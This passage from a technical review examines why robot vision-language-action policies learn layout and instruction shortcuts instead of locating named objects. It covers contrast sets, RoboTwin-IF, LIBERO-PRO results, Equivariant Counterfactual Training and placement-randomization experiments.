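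Hou and Zhao tested the effect of training on demonstrations of new tasks in LIBERO scenes that had only one task each. They fine-tuned π0.5 on scripted demonstrations of one new task and raised its success from 3.75% to 90%. With five new tasks and one original, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they added the other 39 original tasks to that mixture, success on the new tasks reached only 4%.

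They describe the drop as dilution. The drop is based on 50 test episodes per model. Both models trained for 200,000 steps, so each new task received far less training in the larger mixture. The result therefore can't show whether the model went back to inferring the task from the scene or had too little training on the new tasks. A further run on 16 new tasks alone reached 6.2%, less than the 26.2% the model scored on them before this training. Filling the missing cells makes the instruction useful to the policy, but the policy still has to learn the movements.

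Some methods try to add the missing combinations of layout and task without new recordings. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks a vision-language model what else the robot could have done at certain points in a recording, such as turning left towards a door where it had turned right. A simpler policy, trained on basic commands like "turn left", then supplies actions for the new instruction. This improved instruction following by 27% in navigation, and by a similar amount when a robot arm had to pick among distractors. The synthetic action sequences are short and don't include images of what would have happened next.

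In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) reuse demonstrations from other scenes. Their training data might show a yellow cube going to a yellow plate and a green cube going to a green plate, but never the yellow cube going to the green plate. They keep a recorded image, change the instruction to the missing combination, and train the network's internal representation of the current step to match its representation of the same step in demonstrations that include it. This raised success on missing combinations for three VLA models in two simulated benchmarks.

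Recording fewer combinations is sometimes a sound plan. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) studies whether a policy can handle new combinations of factors after seeing each value of each factor separately. With layouts and tasks, however, such a plan can create the shortcut that balancing should remove. If an operator records one task in every layout and every task in one layout, the remaining layouts each appear with only one task, so the layout determines the task there.

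### Impossible tasks and failed demonstrations

Tasks and layouts cannot be fully independent if some tasks are impossible in some layouts. Suppose one kitchen has a mug and a bowl, and another has a mug and a kettle, so the bowl is never the target in the second kitchen. If both kitchens are used equally often and the target is chosen uniformly within each, the layout reveals half a bit of information about the task. This does no harm, because the agent still has one full bit of uncertainty in each kitchen. The designer should therefore aim for $H(T\mid L)$ close to $\log_2 k$ in every layout, where $k$ is the number of tasks possible in that layout, and need not reduce the mutual information to zero. For existing data, the corresponding weight is $1/\big(k\,p(T\mid L)\big)$, which gives the same weights of 0.56 and 5 in the example with 200 episodes.

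The number of feasible goals can also shrink during a task. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut long recordings of a robot filling a puzzle board into clips with one placement each. In 245 of the 1,011 clips they annotated, only one loose piece was left, so the scene alone determined which piece came next. Reweighting these clips cannot make the instruction necessary, so the designer has to leave them out or put more pieces on the table.

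Automatic pipelines usually discard episodes in which the scripted expert fails, which can unbalance tasks that were sampled evenly. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) keeps a generated environment only if a planner with full knowledge of the simulator completes the task, and *MolmoB0T* replans until it finds a successful trajectory. Suppose a generator produces 100 tasks for the mug and 100 for the bowl, and the planner completes 90 of the mug tasks and 30 of the bowl tasks. Three quarters of the remaining tasks are then for the mug, and uncertainty about the task falls from 1 bit to 0.81.

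Generating more bowl episodes until there are 90 restores the counts but can leave a subtler cue. If the planner reaches the bowl only when nothing is in front of it, the bowl will be unobstructed in every bowl episode but blocked in many mug episodes. The generator can avoid this by testing every goal in a scene before recording, then keeping or discarding the whole scene.

### From balanced labels to contrast sets

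Balancing tasks across layout types removes only the cues that the types capture. Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image usually matched the answer. They tested the network on images in which colour and digit were unrelated, and also recorded its accuracy on the combination of colour and digit where it did worst.

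| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour usually matches the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced by colour and answer | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced the same way, with a second cue left in | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced the same way, with colour partly set by the answer | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The second cue was a green cross, whose position also tended to match the answer. In the last row, the digit influenced the colour, so the colour still gave information about the answer after balancing. The generator that always puts the requested object in the middle leaves the same kind of cue.

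A contrast set closes this gap by grouping episodes that have the same starting scene but different goal inputs, such as one request for the mug and one for the bowl. Every property of the starting scene then occurs equally often with each goal, including properties the designer didn't think of, so knowing the exact layout still leaves $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty about which of the $k$ goals was given.

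The idea has an older counterpart in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. Models there could often take the opposite shortcut, guessing the answer from the question without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired almost every question in an existing dataset with two similar images that call for different answers. Models trained on the old data did poorly on the new pairs. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) applies the principle to newer models, with three images and answers for each of 300 questions. The question alone suggests only one of the three answers.

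Fairness researchers had also found early on that equal counts are a weak safeguard, as in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), a paper on gender bias in image recognition. Photographs of real scenes can at best be similar, so a pair may still differ in ways that nobody intended. A simulator can avoid this by starting two episodes from identical images.

### How RoboTwin-IF builds contrast sets

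Ji and colleagues built a generator of this kind, RoboTwin-IF, on the two-armed robot simulator RoboTwin 2.0. Many generators choose a task template and fill its slots one by one. If such a generator swaps a red mug for some other red object, "the red one" may suddenly fit two things, or the new object may be impossible to grasp. RoboTwin-IF instead writes down everything that a scene and its goals must satisfy together, and then searches for scenes that do. It has eight stages:

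1. Simulated trials establish which objects each arm can grasp and which pairs of objects come to rest stably in, on or on top of each other.
2. The generator defines 43 scene families. Each lists abstract roles, such as a target and a similar object, with constraints on them and all the goals that the scene must support.
3. A solver chooses objects for all the roles at once, which yields 47,269 concrete families.
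4. The generator writes out the goals of each family, 161,296 in total.
5. A layout solver places the objects, once per scene, for all goals together. It produces 81,396 scenes.
6. Each goal receives a written instruction and an automatic check of success. After removing 1,056 tasks with ambiguous descriptions, the generator has 208,155 task records.
7. A verifier compares goals in pairs. It accepts a pair if the two share a scene and differ in exactly one respect, such as the colour of the target or the arm to use. Of 158,628 pairs, 157,668 pass, and they form 135,081 contrast sets of two to four goals.
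8. A scripted expert attempts each task three times. The generator accepts 68,214 tasks and exports 203,148 demonstrations.

The fifth stage does the most to keep the layout from revealing the goal. For example, the robot may have to lift either a white shoe or a brown one, and both shoes start in the same places whichever one the instruction names. A layout is accepted only if a motion planner finds a collision-free way to grasp and lift the object for every goal. Before any expert runs, this test removes many scenes in which only one goal is possible. Ji and colleagues also switch off domain randomization so that the paired episodes start from identical images, and check where the requested objects tend to be placed.

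In the last stage, the generator runs the success checks for every goal in the scene, including the ones the expert was not pursuing. In one scene, for example, one task is to put a toy car between a package and a phone stand, and another is to put it to the right of both. If the checks for both goals pass, the outcome is ambiguous, and if only the unintended goal's check passes, the expert has done the other task. Moving any unrelated object by more than 4 millimetres also counts against a run. The generator keeps a task if at least two of its three runs achieve the intended goal and no other. The objects the task mentions must also be large and distinct enough in the robot's camera image for the instruction to make sense.

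Only about a third of the task records pass this stage, and the generator accepts or rejects each one separately, so a contrast set can lose a goal and leave a scene with only one task. If each goal in a pair had an independent one-in-three chance of passing, only a fifth of the pairs with any survivor would keep both. Goals in the same scene probably pass or fail together more often than that, but the published totals don't show how many pairs stay intact, because they count contrast sets before this filter and single tasks after it. Anyone training on the data should recount the tasks per scene and drop scenes with only one left.

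### What training on contrast sets achieved

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenWAM on these demonstrations. OpenWAM is a world action model, a policy that predicts future video frames along with the robot's actions. They tested it on grasping and holding one object in 16 scenes kept out of training, with 20 attempts per instruction. Its success rate rose from 11% to 48%.

This is a large gain, but it doesn't show by itself that the policy learned to follow instructions. Nearly all the test scenes had two candidate objects. A policy that grasped the same one every time, whatever the instruction, would succeed in about half the attempts, so some or even most of the improvement could come from better grasping.

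Other measurements suggest that the instruction did come to matter more. Ji and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell from the network's internal activations which visible object the instruction referred to. A classifier that ignores the instruction scores 50%. The average score rose from 51.5% before fine-tuning to 77.5% after a longer run on more of the data. The network also tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher classifier scores, though the link was weak, with only 15 scenes. These results show that the network represents the requested object more clearly, but they do not establish how often it acts on that information.

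In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues chose 50 RoboTwin-IF scenes with two instructions each and trained three world action models on demonstrations of only one instruction per scene. OpenWAM then carried out the demonstrated instructions in 99.0% of attempts and the undemonstrated ones in 7.6%. The other two models also scored below 10% on the undemonstrated instructions.

The team then added labels to the first camera image, marking the object or destination that each of the two instructions referred to. The models had to predict these labels during training, but received no new demonstrations. OpenWAM's success on the undemonstrated instructions rose to 54.4%, with almost no loss on the demonstrated ones. Such labels can be added to old recordings even when the scene no longer exists and nobody can demonstrate the missing task. The labels helped more with choosing an object than with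 choosing a destination. OpenWAM lifted the right object in 71.2% of attempts, but when the two instructions differed in where to put an object down, it succeeded in only 37.6%.

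## Giving each task several layouts

Contrast sets encourage a policy to use the instruction, but it can do so without looking for the named object. Suppose the mug always stands on the left side of the table and the bowl on the right, and people ask for each half the time. The policy can then learn the instruction shortcut of reaching left for "mug" and right for "bowl". If someone swaps the objects and asks for the mug, the robot will pick up the bowl.

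Ignoring the scene has a price of the same form as ignoring the goal, with the two exchanged:

$$H(a\mid g)-H(a\mid s,g)=I(a;s\mid g).$$

For a reaching movement, the scene mainly supplies the target's location, $P$. Anyone who sees the scene and hears the instruction $g$ knows $P$, so the scene contributes $H(P\mid g)$ bits, the uncertainty about $P$ that remains after hearing the instruction alone. This is 0 bits if the mug always stands on the left and 1 bit if it stands on either side equally often.

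A training set therefore has to meet two conditions:

- **Several tasks per layout.** The same scene occurs with different instructions, so $H(T\mid L)$ is well above zero.
- **Several layouts per task.** The same instruction occurs in scenes that call for different actions, so $H(P\mid g)$ is well above zero. A new tablecloth doesn't count, because the old movement still works.

| | Target always in the same place | Target's place varies |
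|---|---|---|
| One task per layout | Scene alone or instruction alone is enough | Scene alone is enough |
| Several tasks per layout | Instruction alone is enough | Policy needs both |

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) observes that the demonstrations of each LIBERO task share nearly the same layout, so each object is always in about the same place. All of LIBERO therefore belongs in the middle column of the table, with the Object and Spatial suites in the upper row and the Goal suite in the lower row.

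### The position and task changes in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO, the test suite by Zhou and colleagues, includes one change for each condition. The position change keeps the instruction but moves objects, usually by swapping the target with another object. The task change keeps the scene but asks for a different object or action. The suite also varies the objects' appearance, the wording of the instruction and the surroundings, but the recorded movement usually still works in those tests. An average over all the tests can therefore mislead. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO without solving any position or task test.

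Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed in over 90% of ordinary LIBERO episodes. Success mostly fell to near zero under the position and task changes, though π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite after position changes. When they removed the target, the arm still closed its gripper where the target usually stood.

The early scores for the task change need correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues explain that the released test code took the instruction from the name of the scene file, so the robot was given the old request but scored on the new one. With the right instruction, π0.5 averages 26% on the task change instead of the 1% on the public leaderboard. The altered tasks are feasible, since a scripted controller that knew every object's position completed 90 of 100 on the Object suite. The error did not affect the position change, where π0.5 averages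 27%, compared with 96% in ordinary episodes.

These scores don't show why the policy fails. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark, describes arms that move to the target's old position but cautions that this alone doesn't establish memorization as the cause. The policy might be inferring the task from the scene, recalling a place from the instruction, or failing to recognize the target.

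### Where the gripper first closes

Zhang and colleagues used a gripper test to find the scene shortcut in three VLAs and the instruction shortcut in three others. In the same test, they also changed object positions by swapping the target with another object in five LIBERO-Object tasks. Five of the six models then closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the target. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the target in 42 of 200 episodes.

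Under the position change, both shortcuts lead to the target's old place, because the scene's usual task sends the arm there and the instruction's target stood there in training. To separate the shortcuts, the team left the scenes unchanged and gave the instruction from another object's task. Suppose the scene belongs to the soup task and the instruction names the butter. A policy that infers the task from the scene goes to the soup. One that uses a memorized place for the instruction goes to where the butter stood in the butter task, and one that finds the butter goes to where it stands in the soup scene.

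| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Almost no model found the object, whichever shortcut it used. Both shortcuts fit the Object demonstrations equally well, so those demonstrations cannot determine which one a model learns. But the rest of the training set may affect this. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had trained only on the Object suite, where the scene always identifies the task. π0.5 had also trained on the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies it.

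The instruction shortcut is hard to detect when objects move only a short distance. When Zhang and colleagues moved ten objects to new places, π0.5 closed on the target in 179 of 200 episodes if the target had moved less than 20 cm. It did so in 16 of 143 episodes between 20 and 30 cm, and in none of 246 beyond 30 cm. They suggest that the cameras help the arm adjust the end of a remembered movement but do not redirect it across the table. Shifting each object by a few centimetres, as LIBERO's generator does, therefore does little to discourage recall.

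### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

A policy may have located the target even when its arm returns to the old place. Attention is the mechanism by which one token in the network draws information from others, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the attention from the object's name went to each part of the main camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share on the bottle's new place rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the bottle.

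To find out whether π0.5 used this information, the team blocked, in turn, each of the two routes by which the instruction can reach the action tokens. On the image route, the image tokens first attend to the instruction, which can mark the patch showing the named object, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction's words. The team ran these tests over 200 episodes with exchanged targets, without changing the picture or the words.

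| Routes left open | First closures on the moved target | First closures at its training place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Direct only | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Image only | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Neither | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of closures on the target excludes two tasks in which the exchange had put the target at another task's training position, because the arm might simply have learned to go there. This is why the robot completed more tasks than one would expect from the count when only the image route was open.

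By this count, π0.5 never reached the moved target when the image route was blocked. Blocking the direct route instead made it reach the target more than twice as often as it did with both routes open. The policy could therefore locate the target to some extent and was already using that ability, but the direct route moved the arm back toward the memorized position.

Further tests examined what the direct route carries. In the alphabet soup task, when the action tokens read the soup's instruction, the arm first closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes and on the moved soup in 21. When they read another object's instruction or none, it first closed at the old place in only 9 episodes and on the moved soup in 41.

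In the original scenes, by contrast, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still closed on the target in 199 of 200 episodes. In a separate run of 250 original episodes with the image route blocked instead, the arm closed on the target in 213. Either route is usually enough when the target is where it has always been, so training on the demonstrations does little to make the policy find the object rather than recall its place.

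The two routes partly overlap, because the action tokens attend to instruction tokens that have themselves attended to the image. The result also depends on the model. In π0, blocking the direct route never made the gripper close on the moved target, and the link between names and objects was already weak before fine-tuning on LIBERO. Varied layouts might only need to make π0.5 rely on an ability it already has, whereas π0 would have to acquire that ability. Zhang and colleagues also turned their two blocks into a correction that works while the robot runs, without retraining.

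### Familiar movements in a shared scene

The LIBERO-Goal training set has several tasks per layout but only one layout per task. Chen and colleagues ran 381 episodes with π0.5 on this and three other suites, changing the instruction, the scene or both. An annotator compared each video with the demonstrations. In 69% of episodes, the robot repeated a familiar behaviour: the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27% and moved without a coherent pattern in 4%.

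| Suite | Episodes | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture | Followed the change | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

On Goal, 99 of 120 episodes matched a familiar behaviour, and in 44 of those the robot carried out a different task from the original. When the team changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the robot carried out another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 episodes. The wording clearly affected what the robot did, but mostly by changing which known movement it performed.

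The overall 69% includes episodes with two kinds of change under which the familiar movement could still be right: a 10 cm shift of the target and a reworded location. Without those episodes, the share is 87% of 291. A second annotator independently labelled 117 episodes and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7, a VLA with a different architecture, repeated familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

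Some of the new instructions used verbs or combinations that the robot had never seen demonstrated, so its failure to carry them out is weak evidence of a shortcut. What it did instead is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" to describe the movement, and do not claim that the network stores and looks up whole trajectories.

In nine Object episodes, the team swapped the target with another object and then moved that other object 10 cm from the target's old place. The arm followed the moved object every time, although it was the wrong one. The policy had chosen its target from memory but was using the camera to finish the movement, rather than replaying fixed coordinates. This fits the distances that Zhang and colleagues measured.

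Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network's internal state causes these choices. They replaced the state that π0.5's action module reads with one computed from another task's first image and instruction. The arm then ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 controls. Because the new state came from both the image and the instruction, this result doesn't isolate the instruction's effect. The robot also never completed the other task, perhaps because the new state didn't reflect the live scene.

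### Why more of the same demonstrations do not help

Chen and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training objective. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use flow matching, which produces an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. In training, the algorithm takes a recorded action sequence $a$, a noise sample $a_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

$$a_t=(1-t)\,a_0+t\,a.$$

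The network sees the mixture, the scene and the instruction, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded action, $a-a_0$. With squared error, the best possible prediction is the average direction given everything the network sees:

$$v^*(a_t,t\mid s,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,g\big].$$

If each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, then knowing $g$ almost fixes $a$, and dropping the scene hardly changes the average:

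$$\mathbb{E}\big[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,g\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,g\big].$$

A policy that chooses its movement from the instruction alone can then get nearly as low a loss as one that finds the target. As with the scene shortcut, training can produce such a policy, but won't necessarily do so.

By the same argument, recording more demonstrations in the same layouts shouldn't help, because every new one is consistent with both solutions. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 once on each of three sets, containing 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations. From the smallest set to the largest, success after position exchanges changed by less than five percentage points on three suites and fell from 40% to 24% on Object.

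Reinforcement learning on the original scenes did not help either. After 40 epochs, the policy trained on the original demonstrations stayed within four points of its earlier success rate on every position and task test. In those scenes, a robot that remembers where the target is earns the same reward as one that looks for it.

### Equivariant Counterfactual Training

Chen and colleagues propose Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) as a remedy. ECT keeps the instruction and changes the scene so that the old movement no longer works, whereas CAST, described above, keeps the image and changes the instruction. ECT adds new data and groups examples differently during training.

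For LIBERO, the team made the data from existing demonstrations:

1. Mirror the layout from left to right, from front to back or both. In some tasks, also shift the objects.
2. Transform the gripper's path in the same way.
3. Replay the new path in the new scene with a controller, and record the movement it achieves. This step is necessary because the robot's base stays where it was, so the arm cannot simply mirror its joint movements.
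4. Keep the new demonstration if it completes the task.

The ECT loss trains on both members of a pair in the same update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}=L(s,g,a)+L(s',g,a').$$

Here $s'$ is the new scene, $a'$ is the movement it requires, and $L$ is the ordinary imitation loss. Nothing penalizes the policy for using the shortcut, but the two examples, which have the same instruction and different movements, now always contribute to the same learning step.

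To separate the effects of the data and the loss, the team trained three versions of π0.5 on LIBERO, each with three random seeds. All three versions used the same number of steps and examples per update, and the language model was frozen. The team also compared three versions on a real UR5e arm, each trained on 400 demonstrations. The table gives success after position exchanges on LIBERO and success with objects at unseen positions on the UR5e.

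| Test | Original layouts | More layouts, examples drawn separately | More layouts, examples paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Mean of the four suites | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| UR5e | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The new data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained on LIBERO, and pairing accounts for the other 3. Pairing's contribution is uncertain, because it helped most on Long, by 5 points, and the standard deviation between seeds there was 5 to 7 points. The mirrored scenes did not simply reproduce the test scenes, since objects in even the closest match were an average of 6.4 cm from their test positions.

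The UR5e experiment tests the two conditions more directly. Four objects and a box stood on a table, and the instruction named the object to put in the box. The standard version learned from 100 demonstrations per object in one layout. Its data had several tasks per layout, as in a contrast set, but only one layout per task. The other two versions learned from 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts, so their data met both conditions with the same total number of demonstrations.

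All three versions worked well in the original layout, with 40, 37 and 37 successes in 40 trials. The standard version succeeded in 3 of 40 trials at positions that no training layout had used. Spreading the same effort over four layouts raised this to 30, and pairing raised it to 35, though the difference between 30 and 35 could be due to chance. A contrast set in one layout therefore taught the robot which object to fetch, but not how to find it in a new position.

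CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with drawers, sliders, switches and blocks, already contains the same instructions in three scenes whose fixtures are in different places. The team tested policies in a fourth scene, on sequences of five tasks. Pairing the existing demonstrations, with no new data, raised the share of completed sequences from 58% to 76%. Constructed data alone gave 66%, and constructed data with pairing gave 71%, but those policies saw each example less often because the dataset was larger.

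Pairing thus mattered far more on CALVIN than on LIBERO, but the CALVIN comparison used only one training run per version. Pairing also alters the mix of original and new examples and, at the same time, gives both members of a pair the same noise sample and time. Chen and colleagues leave open how pairing works.

### What new layouts leave unchanged

New layouts mainly help with the factors they vary. ECT raised average success under LIBERO-PRO's task change from 21% to 28%, a much smaller gain than under the position change, and pairing contributed nothing to the task-change gain. Outside the Goal suite, a mirrored scene usually comes with the same single task as its original, so a policy can still infer the task from the scene. On Goal, where ten tasks share each mirrored scene, success under the task change rose by 15 percentage points, compared with 8 on Object, 3 on Long and 0 on Spatial.

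That ordering fits the two conditions, but it did not hold when the team trained all of π0.5's parameters. Success under the task change then rose 17 points over the official model on Object and only 5 on Goal. This comparison is less controlled because the official model's training also differed in other ways.

Tests with altered Spatial instructions show the limit more clearly. When Chen and colleagues named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 episodes, while the ECT version did so in 3 of 30. When they named a new object instead of the bowl, both versions usually still picked up the bowl. Destinations appear in several places in the training data, but every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so the policy never has to read the object's name during training.

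Singh and Kanjilal regenerated LIBERO's demonstrations with objects and fixtures at random positions and angles, and moved tasks into other LIBERO environments that contained the named objects. This gives each task more layouts and each environment more tasks. Their policy averaged 52% on the task change, twice the figure for π0.5. But the policy also receives a list of object positions from a separate vision module, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

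### Making the required action visible

A new layout can satisfy the rule about different actions and still make training worse. In an early version of ECT for LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene only from front to back, and success in ordinary episodes fell from 94% to 24%.

Their explanation is that front-to-back mirroring changed the required movement but hardly changed the image. The most prominent objects still appeared in similar parts of the image, so the policy could not distinguish scenes that required one movement from scenes that required the other. The designer wants $H(P\mid g)$ to be high and $H(P\mid s,g)$ to be close to zero. If $s$ is what the policy could distinguish in the image, mirroring raised both.

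A policy that picked one of the two movements at random would have succeeded about half the time, so this policy may also have blended them or switched between them on the way. Mirroring from left to right kept ordinary success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror brought it to 97%. Success after position exchanges stayed below 8% in both trial runs, which used one suite at a time and a lighter form of fine-tuning. The policy could learn from the new data when the scenes looked different, but that difference alone did not teach it to find objects.

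The instruction must also remain true in the new layout. "The bowl next to the plate" no longer identifies a bowl if the generator moves the plate across the table. Singh and Kanjilal therefore gave tasks with such instructions only small displacements. This keeps the wording valid but makes it easier for a policy to rely on recall, since a memorized movement often still works after a small displacement.

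Finally, the number of layouts matters. Suppose the mug is on the left at one table and on the right at the other, with the bowl opposite it, and people ask for both objects at both tables. The mug's place varies and each table has two tasks, so the training set passes both tallies. But a robot can still recall the mug's place from the table and the word "mug". To detect this, the designer has to count places for each combination of layout type and instruction, and check that $H(P\mid K,g)$ is also well above zero.

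The UR5e trials at unseen positions test for such recall, as does any test on pairings of object and region that were left out of training. The robot succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, which shows that it was doing more than repeating movements from four layouts unchanged. It may still not have located every object from scratch, because a policy that can adjust a remembered movement by up to 20 cm can cover much of a table with only a few well-spread memories.

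## Spreading objects over the whole workspace

If a policy can cover much of a table by memorizing a few cases, a natural remedy is to let every object start anywhere on it. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* by widening the range of starting positions in steps and training new policies at each step. With objects spread over the whole table, neither of their two VLAs grasped the requested object in more than 6% of episodes. However, other teams have used widely randomized layouts to train VLAs that do pick out the named object.

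### The placement ladder

In the simulator, a robot arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction specifies which one to grasp. The skill is the same for all five, so the instruction only determines the choice of object.

Under small jitter, each object has its own region of 4 × 6 cm, about as large as the regions in LIBERO. The regions grow to 8 × 12 cm under medium jitter and 12 × 16 cm under large jitter. In the full random setting, any object can start anywhere in an area of 35 × 50 cm, as long as objects don't collide. This restriction can itself create patterns in the layouts.

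The demonstrations come from reinforcement learning agents that receive the exact position of every object. These agents succeed in 85% to 98% of episodes, and the team kept only the successful episodes. This gave them up to 100,000 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds each.

They fine-tuned SmolVLA, which has 0.45 billion parameters, and π0.5, which has 3.6 billion, and measured three rates over 100 test episodes:

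- **Success:** the robot holds the requested object at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** the robot grasps some object at some point.
- **Reach:** the gripper ends within 5 cm of the requested object.

| Policy | Placement | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small jitter | Similar to LIBERO | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 500 | 37% | 48% | 93% |
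| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 1,000 | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Full random | 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Full random | 100,000 | 6% | 15% | 16% |

The number of demonstrations changes along with the range, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of range. SmolVLA's rise from 37% to 41% came with twice as many demonstrations and could also be due to chance, but its fall to 2% happened despite ten times as many.

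### Why high reach points to region cues

Under medium and large jitter, SmolVLA's gripper nearly always ended close to the requested object but held it in fewer than half the episodes. Getting within 5 cm takes only a rough idea of where the object is, and the policy can get that from the instruction alone if each object has its own region. This is a form of the instruction shortcut in which the policy remembers a region for each object instead of a point.

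Widening the regions does not weaken this cue as long as they don't overlap. The name still identifies which of the five regions holds the target, which gives $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits of information whether the region is 6 cm long or 16 cm. Wider regions only increase how much information about the target's position within the region must come from the camera. Full random placement is the only setting that removes the 2.3 bits.

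Some geometry shows how far memory alone could go. Suppose the gripper always moved to the middle of the named object's region, or to the middle of the table under full random placement. Counting horizontal distance only, it would end within 5 cm of the target this often:

| Placement | Always going to the middle | SmolVLA's actual reach |
|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | 100% | 100% |
| Medium jitter | 73% | 93% |
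| Large jitter | 41% | 100% |
| Full random | 4% | 4% |

Under large jitter, SmolVLA must therefore have used the camera to adjust its movement within the region rather than only recalling a point. π0.5 similarly adjusted remembered movements in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Without separate regions, SmolVLA came no closer to the target than a gripper that always went to the middle of the table.

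The grasping rates fit this account. Under large jitter, SmolVLA grasped something in 50 episodes and ended with the requested object in 41 of them, so most of its failures were missed grasps rather than wrong choices. Under full random placement, it grasped something in 12 episodes and ended with the requested object in 2 of them, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among five objects.

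### Familiar objects in unfamiliar regions

Emukpere and colleagues tested the region cue more directly in another experiment. They returned to small jitter but let each object appear in three of the five regions during training, and held out the other two for testing. SmolVLA's training therefore included every object and every region, but not the object-region pairs used in the test.

| Pairing of object and region | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
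|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

A robot that moved to one of the five regions at random would reach the target in about 20% of episodes. SmolVLA's 2% is far below that, which suggests the model kept going to the regions where the named object had been during training.

The policy must have used the image to achieve perfect reach on the seen pairings, because the object's name alone left three possible regions. But it need not have looked for the object itself. If each region also took three of the five objects, only 12 or 13 arrangements of all five were possible. A policy could learn to recognize each arrangement and recall where the mug is in it.

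### Ten times as many demonstrations

The team also tested whether more data would help under full random placement. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. The reach rate stayed at 4% for SmolVLA and rose from 11% to 16% for π0.5. With 100 episodes per result, all of these changes could be due to chance.

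Emukpere and colleagues conclude that more data alone does not teach the policy to connect the instruction to the object. But their default settings for full random placement are 30,000 training steps with 128 examples each, or 3.8 million examples. The larger dataset contains 5 million time steps, so at those settings the policy would not have seen all of it even once. The experiment shows that more varied data did not help within a short training run, but a longer run might have had a different result.

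### Is it choosing or grasping that fails?

The team thinks the policies can still grasp but fail to select the object named in the instruction. To test this, the team varied the number of objects under full random placement, using SmolVLA and 10,000 demonstrations.

| Rate | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
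| Grasp-anything | 24% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
| Reach | 38% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

With only one object on the table, the robot had nothing to select but still failed in 85% of episodes, although the team takes the higher success in this setting as confirmation that selection is the problem. The robot reached the object far more often than the 4% it would get by going to the middle of the table, so it had some ability to find it, but it could rarely complete the grasp. A policy with this level of control would succeed in only about 15% of episodes even if it always chose the correct object.

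The result with two objects is also hard to explain just by SmolVLA picking the wrong one. If it had kept its single-object skill and picked between the two at random, success would have halved to about 7% and grasp-anything would have stayed near 24%. Instead, success fell to 2% and grasp-anything to 4%. The second object seems to have disrupted the movement towards either one. This fits most of the failures the team saw, in which the robot moved smoothly and confidently to seemingly arbitrary places.

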